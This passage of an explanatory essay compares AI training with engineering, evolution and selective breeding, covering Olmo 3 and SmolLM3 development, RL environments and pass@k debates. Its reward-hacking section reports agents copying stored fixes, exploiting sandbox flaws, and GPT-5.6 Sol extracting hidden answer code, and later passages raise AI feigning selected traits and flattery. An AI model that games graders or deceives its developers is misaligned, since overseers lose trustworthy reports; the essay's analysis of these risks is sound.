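These results weaken one argument for the evolution view, that evolved abilities surprise people because mutation is random. Citrate use surprised Lenski's laboratory mainly because nobody was breeding or testing for it. A company that replaced gradient descent with evolution strategies and changed nothing else would probably face much the same surprises.

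## How much of a large training run do people design?

People design almost everything around a training run, including the architecture, data, settings and tests, and they choose which runs to keep. These decisions are called the outer loop. People design almost nothing inside the finished network. Two open projects have described the outer loop in detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which the Allen Institute for AI released with their data and code. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face describes how it developed SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters.

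### Starting from a design that works

Developers seldom design an architecture from scratch. Hugging Face advises them to start from an existing one, because other teams have already found its weaknesses through thousands of experiments. Meta based Llama 3's architecture on Llama 2's, and the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, based theirs on DeepSeek-V3's. All of these models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017 in which each piece of text can draw on the pieces before it.

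Olmo 3 keeps most of Olmo 2's design, and one of the few changes saves memory. As a transformer generates text, each layer stores numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) already processed. Developers can calculate how much memory this takes before training, much as an engineer calculates the load on a bridge. A standard network with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B needs 4 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens. In Olmo 3, three out of every four layers use only the most recent 4,096 tokens. For a text of 65,536 tokens, the longest the model accepts, those layers need only a sixteenth of the usual storage, so the total falls by about 70% (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/16 ≈ 0.30). But the team still had to train the model to find out how well it would write.

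### Choosing the text

The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, repetition and languages other than English removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remainder from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion pages, or one in eighty of the original documents, ended up in the training data. Small automatic classifiers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels.

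To decide how much text to use from each topic, the team trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters and a different mixture of text. As a rule of thumb, they trained five models per topic, or 120 models for 24 topics. For each test, they fitted a formula that predicted a model's result from its mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. The chosen mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. When the team used it to train models with a billion parameters, results got worse on only 13 of 54 tests. People chose the tests and the limits, and the search used the fitted formulas to set the proportions.

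A model with 30 million parameters does no better than chance on many tests, so comparing the number of correct answers would reveal little. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts answering correctly.

It is hard to predict by reasoning alone which text will improve a model. Hugging Face reports that adding large numbers of scientific papers, which seem like ideal training material, does not produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, probably because the writing is so specialised. The loss can also be misleading. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the text is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable.

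After pretraining, the Olmo models went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected text. To test a possible source, the team usually mixed 5 billion tokens from it with 5 billion from the web, continued training a model on the mixture, and compared that model with one that had received only web text. For mathematics, they ran 80 such trials on 25 sources and kept five of the sources. They also tested complete mixtures in five rounds, and the average mathematics score rose from 47.4 in the first round to 57.1 in the last.

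One trial exposed a fault that would have been hard to foresee. The team wanted to include example conversations in the midtraining data, and these normally contain special markers for the start and end of each speaker's turn. A model trained with the markers scored 0 on a test of school mathematics, while one trained without them scored 49. The first model printed the markers in its answers, so the grading software couldn't read the answers. A model trained with ordinary text in place of the markers scored 46, and the team removed the markers from the data.

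### From small runs to large ones

Developers have two main ways to reduce the computation a trial needs. They can train a full-sized model on less text, as Hugging Face did when it tested SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens instead of the final 11 trillion. Or they can train a smaller model, as Kimi K2's developers did in some experiments with a model of 3 billion parameters. In Hugging Face's experience, developers can safely rule out a change for a large run if it does harm in a small one, but they need a longer trial before relying on a change that helps.

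The Olmo team developed its recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters and then quickly applied it to the one with 32 billion. But some settings, such as the learning rate, need to change with size. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, gives the settings for several sizes:

| Model | Tokens per step | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 3.7 billion parameters | 19.9 million | 0.0004 |
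| K2-Horizon, 7 billion | 19.9 million | 0.0003 |
| K2-Horizon, 32 billion | 19.9 million | 0.00015 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | About 4 million | 0.0003 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | About 8 million | 0.0006 |

In the K2-Horizon family, larger models have lower learning rates. The Olmo team gave its larger model a higher rate, which Ettinger and colleagues call unintuitive. They note that the larger model also averages its gradient over twice as much text per step, which partly compensates for the higher rate. The K2-Horizon team chose each model's settings based on results from small runs, the model's budget, and practical constraints. Trends from small models narrow the choice, but two competent teams can still choose settings that differ by a factor of four for models of the same size.

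### A component chosen by trial

One of the most successful recent changes to the transformer came from simply trying alternatives. In the original design, part of each layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second table. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several "gated" versions. These versions compute two lists of numbers from the same input and multiply them item by item, so each number in one list can strengthen or weaken its counterpart in the other. They need a third table, so Shazeer made each table a third smaller to keep the comparison fair.

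With the same number of parameters and the same computation, the version called SwiGLU reached a loss of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the original. In shorter runs the gap was 0.053, at least five times the typical variation between repeated runs. Shazeer did not explain why the gated versions worked.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed improvements, and gated versions again did better than the original. A close relative of SwiGLU reached a loss of 1.807, against 1.865 for the original. Six years after Shazeer's remark, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, and investigates how gating affects the progress of gradient descent to find them. Shazeer's joke was accurate about theory, but he did not guess at random. He chose a handful of plausible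 designs, predicted that some might help, and measured the results, much as Durand and Lesley tested propellers.

### When the loss suddenly rises

The loss normally falls during training, but in large runs it sometimes jumps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with these spikes in its models. Engineers could restart from a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the model, but the spikes came back. They found that it helped to calculate in advance which parts of the network would process each token. Because this slows training by about 20%, an automatic monitor turns it on only after a spike, when it also returns training to a slightly earlier state, and later turns it off. Throughout training, the engineers also limited the values inside the SwiGLU components, keeping one of the two lists of values between −10 and 10 and capping part of the other at 10.

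Theory can explain spikes in a very simple case. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers a network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a loss of (*ab* − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever *ab* = 1, which forms the floor of a curved valley. Near the floor, the slope is approximately *κx*, where *x* is the distance from the floor and *κ* = *a*² + *b*² measures how sharply the valley walls curve. A step with learning rate *η* therefore changes the distance to

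*x*(new) = *x* − *ηκx* = (1 − *ηκ*)*x*

If *ηκ* is 2.5, each step multiplies *x* by −1.5, so the parameters land on the opposite wall of the valley, 1.5 times as far from the floor. They move farther out with each step, and the loss keeps rising, until they reach a flatter stretch of the valley where *ηκ* is below 2. In an example with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and training then settles where *κ* is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95 ≈ 2.11.

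Researchers do not know whether the same mechanism causes the spikes in large runs. A bad batch of text does not seem to be enough to cause a spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that spikes did not recur when researchers replayed the same batches from different checkpoints. The paper claims to have found the cause of one slow kind of spike that appears only after long training, but adds that methods for preventing spikes do not necessarily reveal what causes them. DeepSeek's engineers could therefore keep a run on course without fully diagnosing what was going wrong.

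### Choosing the finished model

Some faults appear only in the main run. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at full scale. Developers may also change their plan during the run. The K2-Horizon team changed the mixture of text for its largest model (375 billion parameters) after about 7 trillion tokens, and gradually raised the learning rate again to help the model adjust.

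A run produces many checkpoints, and the last is not always the best. For the larger Olmo model, the team ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and averaged the resulting parameters. The average scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than one run and 1.6 higher than the other, so they kept it. The later stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, involved more trial and error. The team tried four learning rates in parallel for one stage and repeated other stages. They explain that reinforcement learning theory is less developed, so they have to find good settings by experiment. The first finished version took about 56 days from the start of training through evaluation, on up to 1,024 chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. The team then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

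When so many choices are based on test scores, a recipe can fit those tests too closely. The Olmo team therefore set four tests aside until release. The 32-billion-parameter base model beat its predecessor on all four, for example by 77.6 to 64.6 on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the tests that guided development. But the four tests covered abilities the team was already targeting, so they could not reveal an ability nobody had thought of.

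### Where the computing power goes

Development also uses a great deal of computing power outside the main run. For SmolLM3, more than 100 trials, debugging and the restart took a combined 161,280 chip-hours, or 37% of the total. The main run took the other 276,480.

The share spent outside the final runs appears to be much larger at a leading company. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had divided its computing spending in 2024. Press reports based on documents for investors gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a spread of two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and total research and development spending at $5 billion. It estimated that about $500 million of this total went to the final training runs of released models.

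These figures are rough. The estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which puts the cost of the run between about $130 million and nearly $1.2 billion. Even the higher cost would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of spending on research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest pays for basic research, generating training data and models that the companies never release, as well as for choosing the next model's design. This partly explains the contrast with SmolLM3, whose figures cover a single project. Denain and Wu warn that they compare spending rather than calculations, and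 experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

The large share of spending that goes to experiments, billions of dollars, suggests that developers can't work out a good recipe from theory. But the experiments are also evidence of foresight, because developers run them to learn what will happen before committing to an expensive run. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from published results or train on the leaders' outputs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not.

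The size of a final run can also be a poor measure of the effort behind a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less computing power than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more over its whole development, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Does an engineered outer loop make the product engineered?

The outer loop has much in common with ordinary engineering. Unlike in the evolution of Lenski's bacteria, designers choose a goal, compare several ways of reaching it, and discard most failures before they affect the product, as the Olmo team did with the conversation markers.

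But none of these choices specifies how the finished network will do anything. If each of Hugging Face's 100 or so trials settled one yes-or-no question, together they would supply about 100 bits of information, while 3 billion parameters at two bytes each hold 48 billion bits. The choice of text supplies far more information, but people make it mostly through filters and classifiers because nobody could read trillions of tokens. Counting bits understates people's influence, because a single decision to include computer code can affect what the whole network learns, but it does not specify which parameters will represent a loop or how the model will find a bug.

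Researchers have to work out after training which mechanisms a model has learned. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, arrived at particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity in the model that represented Texas, which then led to "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

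They also examined how the model added 36 and 59. It used two pathways that nobody had designed. One estimated the size of the sum while the other worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When they asked how it had done this, the model didn't mention these pathways and instead described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these explanations left out part of the computation. Each one covers how the model handled a single prompt, which is far less than Deep Blue's builders knew about their program. In this respect, the researchers are more like Blount and colleagues, who found the genetic change behind citrate use only after the bacteria had evolved it.

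Engineering the outer loop therefore lets developers control the results they measure, and often predict them to some extent, but it doesn't give them a design for the network. An Olmo developer can predict from small trials that more mathematical text will raise the mathematics score. If the same text also improves an ability that none of the trials measure, the developer may learn of it only after release.

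## Can developers aim training at a chosen ability?

Adding mathematical text to the pretraining data tends to improve a model's mathematics, but it targets that ability only loosely, because the model also learns to predict everything else in the text. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets developers target an ability more narrowly. They pick a task, give the model a setting to act in, and write an automatic grader, which together they call an RL environment.

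### How an RL environment works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing programs. A developer finds an online shop whose software once charged some customers twice, and takes a copy of the code from just before a programmer fixed it. Training on this example then has five parts:

1. **Task.** A prompt describes the fault and asks the model to repair it.
2. **Tools.** The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can open files, edit them and run programs.
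3. **Attempts.** The model tries the task eight times, starting afresh each time.
4. **Grader.** A program runs the shop's tests. One test fails as long as the fault remains, and the others check that the rest of the shop still works. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. **Update.** If three attempts pass, the average score is 0.375. Measured against this average, each passing attempt counts as +0.625 and each failing one as −0.375, and training adjusts the probabilities of their actions accordingly.

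The task must be neither too easy nor too hard, since the model learns nothing when all eight attempts get the same score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

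### Who builds the environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives an unusually full breakdown of the roughly 85,000 tasks used to train the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes many actions in a row with tools. In 50,275 of them the model searches the web, in 24,667 it repairs software, and in 5,908 it writes short programs to solve problems in subjects such as mathematics. The remaining 4,417 are general tasks set in 1,827 artificial environments that another AI agent built.

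To make the repair tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the changes that fixed them. An agent installed each project and applied the known fix. DeepSeek kept the task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. The general tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. In one, the model must plan a three-day trip that never repeats a hotel or restaurant and has a meal budget that depends on the price of the room. DeepSeek discarded every general task that its model failed in all 100 attempts. The reinforcement learning stage used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining.

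Models now do more of the work of building training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent designs a coding task, another sets up the sandbox, several more attempt the task, and an independent agent checks the results for errors and opportunities to cheat. Training this model required running millions of sandboxes at once.

Little of this work is public. *Agent World Model* (2026) released 1,000 synthetic environments, and notes that DeepSeek had released neither its V3.2 environments nor the software that generates them. American developers build some environments themselves and buy others from start-ups and older data-labelling firms. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and in rare cases $20,000. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites at about $20,000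 each, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Even at $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, but it is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026.

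### How well the aiming works

DeepSeek introduced no new algorithms for V4.1-Flash's post-training and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage to better tasks and environments. To target some failures directly, engineers collected cases in which the model had failed DeepSeek's own employees, rebuilt the circumstances as environments, and trained the model on them. The table compares V4.1-Flash with the previous Flash model.

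| Test | What the model has to do | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Change real software | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Carry out long tasks on a computer's command line | 7.6% | 30.0% |
| AutomationBench | Automate office work | 37.7% | 54.8% |
| MathArena Apex | Solve competition mathematics | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 89.9% | 90.9% |
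| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | Answer specialist questions in many subjects | 37.8% | 39.1% |

DeepSeek also changed the pretrained model, so the table does not isolate the effect of RL. The coding scores that DeepSeek recorded during RL are better evidence, and they kept rising as training went on.

The largest gains were on the kinds of work the environments covered. Scores on the two question-and-answer tests, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, hardly changed, although a program can check their answers too. GPQA had little room left for improvement. Humanity's Last Exam had plenty, but it may have improved little because it demands a great deal of specialist knowledge. DeepSeek classes it as a reasoning test, but also notes that pretraining largely determines how well a model does on knowledge-heavy tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of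 the field, reports that the reasoning skills models learn from checkable tasks help much less with general questions. Developers can therefore aim training this way only at tasks whose results can be checked, and even then a large gain is not guaranteed.

Training on one task can improve performance on similar tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed earlier open models on tool-use tests with tools and settings that were not in its RL training. The founder of a company that makes RL environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them transfers less well to other tasks.

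### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

RL might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining. In the second case, developers could detect the abilities before RL by giving the pretrained model many attempts at each problem.

Both sides of this dispute rely on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

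pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

RL can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and before RL a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages only 50%.

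*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

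With so many attempts, a model may reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. They concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the models used after RL. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing of the curves and calls the answer decisive, but its test had only 30 problems, so each problem was worth more than three percentage points.

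The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues (2025) continued RL for much longer than usual. According to the survey *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that the longer training let the model solve some problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling. The survey also reports that the gains appeared on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, while performance on other tasks reached a plateau.

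Yue and colleagues compare averages over a whole test, whereas their critics look for individual problems that become solvable. The average can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore followed only problems that the model failed to solve at the start, and found that some became solvable during training. Some of these successes could be luck, because a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. To measure the gain from training, one must subtract the number of these problems that the original model would solve in a second round of attempts.

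RL may add more when a task takes several dependent steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original solved 77. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five, so the result is only suggestive. On mathematics, which the training did not include, both models solved 84 out of 100 problems. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its trained search agent scored higher in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen, though Yue and colleagues usually saw the original models catch up only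 after more than sixteen attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new skills by making simpler ones reliable enough to combine. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the task in about 0.08% of attempts, so it would usually not succeed even once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 95% on each of these steps, which the model could already do, the model completes the whole task about 36% of the time.

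Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for both sets of results. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were far more common than others, and then trained it further with RL. Practice on the rare digits at first increased the share of images the network could label correctly within several attempts. With more practice, the network forgot the common digits and the share fell again. The researchers think language models behave similarly. In mathematics, where the models already perform well, forgetting can cancel out the gains on hard problems, whereas in an unfamiliar field they have less to forget.

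Most ordinary RL therefore probably makes existing abilities more reliable, and longer or better-directed RL can extend them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both one attempt and 256 attempts per problem when a teacher provides guidance on problems near the limit of a model's ability. DeepSeek dropped general tasks that its model never solved in 100 attempts, which shows how much RL depends on the abilities a model gains in pretraining. Developers can choose which of these abilities to strengthen, but they did not design the range available to them. In practice, the difference between strengthening an ability and creating one doesn't always matter. Raising an ability's success rate from one in a thousand attempts to one in three can turn it from something of little use into something very useful or dangerous, even if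 the model had it all along.

### Where did Mythos Preview's security skills come from?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model so capable at computer security that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. Security skills help defenders find and repair weaknesses in software, but they also help attackers exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model must turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

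Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which were a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, the company obtained these abilities while aiming for others.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic did train the model by RL on security tasks. This is a guess from outside the company, but security would suit RL well. Checking with a program whether an attack succeeded is usually far easier than devising one, and Anthropic already had sandboxes for training models to write software. Mythos Preview's gains also seem to have been greatest in security, smaller in programming and smaller again in most other areas, a pattern targeted training would tend to produce.

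The two explanations make different predictions. If security skill is a by-product, it should rise along with programming ability in other companies' models too, and Mythos Preview should have acquired most of it even if its training had included no security tasks. If the skill came from targeted RL, it should have risen sharply when the security tasks were introduced, and a developer with a weaker model but similar environments should be able to catch up quickly.

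Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen security tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This estimate does not show whether its general ability also departed from trend. The advance was clear in exploiting known weaknesses but less clear in finding new ones, because companies were also spending much more on the search and earlier models may have been able to find many of the same flaws.

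Epoch AI also reports that an early version of the model was about as good at security as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. RL on security tasks would likely produce a large late gain like this, but more RL on ordinary programming could have produced it too.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the simulation's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could attack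 a well-protected company.

General reliability could account for much of that improvement. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would complete them all in 3% of attempts, and one that got each right 96.3% of the time would do so in 30%. Real steps vary in difficulty and affect one another, but the calculation shows that a large improvement doesn't require a large gain in security knowledge.

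DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1-Flash, also gives some support to Anthropic's account. It scored 15.3% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known security weaknesses, up from 1.8% for its predecessor. DeepSeek describes training environments for programming and general office work but mentions none devoted to security. It may have used some without mentioning them, and the pretrained model also changed, which may explain part of the gain.

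Neither Epoch AI nor AISI discusses how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, and tests of the finished model cannot establish this. Anthropic's phrase "explicitly train" also does not rule out intermediate cases. For example, a set of programming tasks might include many that require the model to repair a security flaw, and practising these repairs will teach it a good deal about how such flaws work.

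To settle the question, Anthropic would have to disclose how many of its RL tasks involved security, including purely defensive ones, how much security material it added in the later stages of pretraining, and how the model scored on security before and after each stage. Testing the pretrained model with hundreds of attempts per task would show whether it already had the ability before RL. The most direct test would be to train two identical models, one with the security-related tasks and one without, and compare them. Anthropic could do this with smaller models and let an independent evaluator inspect the details instead of publishing its methods.

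If Anthropic's account is right, Mythos Preview's security skills are a strong recent example of an ability that nobody set out to build. They still differ from citrate use in Lenski's bacteria, because Anthropic was regularly testing its models for such skills. If the other account is right, the jump came from aiming at a known goal, which makes it much more like the first transatlantic flight.

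### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

RL strengthens whatever the grader rewards, which may not be what the developer wanted. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In the example of the online shop, the programmer's later fix may still be in the project's stored history. A model that finds the fix can copy it without diagnosing the fault. If one attempt passes by diagnosing the fault, another passes by copying and six fail, the average score is 0.25 and each success scores 0.75 above it. Training therefore encourages diagnosis and copying equally. Copying may soon become more common, because it works every time.

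Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek frequently saw agents try to cheat, sometimes by exploiting newly published flaws in the sandbox software or by getting answers from a service meant to supply software packages. Its engineers restricted what each sandbox could reach and removed project histories and stored files from the coding tests, but they still caught models looking for ways to cheat. When developers improve a model's general skill at finding weaknesses in software, they also make it better at finding weaknesses in the grader.

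Cheating makes it hard to know how far an ability has progressed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

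| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although all three use the same attempts by the same model. Counting an attempt that ended in cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for the wrong skill, and discarding it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

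METR's result does not prove that OpenAI's graders had rewarded cheating because, as METR points out, the instructions and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. But RL would produce cheating if graders often failed to catch it, and a developer who looked only at the scores would see an improvement.

Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but a model could then learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without being caught, and both would score equally well. METR therefore found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and would become more concerned about hidden problems if future models appeared to misbehave much less.

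## Is selective breeding a better comparison than either?

In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward, and training finds behaviour that earns the reward. Animal breeders similarly decide which animals reproduce and where they live, but they do not design the genetic differences they choose among, and for most of history they knew nothing about genes. Breeding has a deliberate goal, like engineering, and a mechanism that nobody designed, like natural selection.

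### The case for the comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so an AI might likewise end up indifferent to what its developers trained it for. Those who prefer the breeding comparison reply that this sets the wrong standard. Dogs acquired habits that worked in the places where people kept them, and people had chosen both the places and the habits. Most dogs turned out well by the breeders' own standard, even though they did not come to want as many puppies as possible in every conceivable environment.

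Like neural network training, learning in the human brain involves many small adjustments in response to experience. Selective breeding is closer to training in another respect, because breeders and AI developers choose what to reward, while parents cannot choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. Cheating or bullying can feel good to a child. AI developers can also end up rewarding cheating if they use a faulty grader.

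Selective breeding resembles the way developers choose between models much more than it resembles gradient descent. A single step of gradient descent has no population of candidates and rejects nothing, whereas developers train many models, test them and continue with the best. The Olmo team also averaged the parameters of two runs, rather as a breeder crosses two good animals.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Training a neural network |
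|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion? | Nobody | Breeders | Developers, through the loss, the graders and the outer loop |
| Who chooses the environment? | Nobody | Mostly breeders | Developers, through the data and RL environments |
| Where do changes come from? | Mutation and mixing of genes | Mutation and mixing of genes | Mostly calculated gradients |
| Who designs the mechanism? | Nobody | Nobody | People design the architecture, but not what the parameters learn |

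### Degrees of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use the comparison with selective breeding to answer a 2023 argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. Hendrycks pointed out that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, because they vary, some spread more than others, and new systems inherit features from older ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, so he expected competition between companies to produce selfish AI.

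The two philosophers accept that AI development meets the conditions, but so does dog breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed treating natural selection as a matter of degree. He argued that a population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A typical case also involves many small variations, each with a small effect on success.

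AI development differs from typical cases of selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a model can inherit features from many unrelated predecessors, and engineers sometimes replace whole components at once. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people with some foresight decide what to keep. People could guide selection even if every variation were random.

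The paper borrows a test from biology, which counts a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI passes easily, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that then competed. An AI that copied itself without supervision would be more like a feral animal, and if the copies varied, natural selection could take over. The paper agrees with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

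Passing the test does not make a system safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. People can also select carelessly. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a chosen result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Chatbots' tendency to flatter looks like a result of unconscious selection, since developers rewarded answers that people liked.

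Unlike a dog, an advanced AI might also work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich respond that a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to pretend, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument relies on selection to produce those aims. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because a model might pick up selfish aims from human writing or as a side effect of training for something else.

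### Forecasting without genes

Breeders took a long time to discover their methods. *Origins of Innovation*, an essay on the history of animal breeding, describes how they had to discard many wrong theories before they understood, without needing to know about DNA, that both parents contribute about equally, that chance plays a large part, and that selection over many generations can greatly change a population's average.

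Twentieth-century geneticists turned it into a formula known as the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

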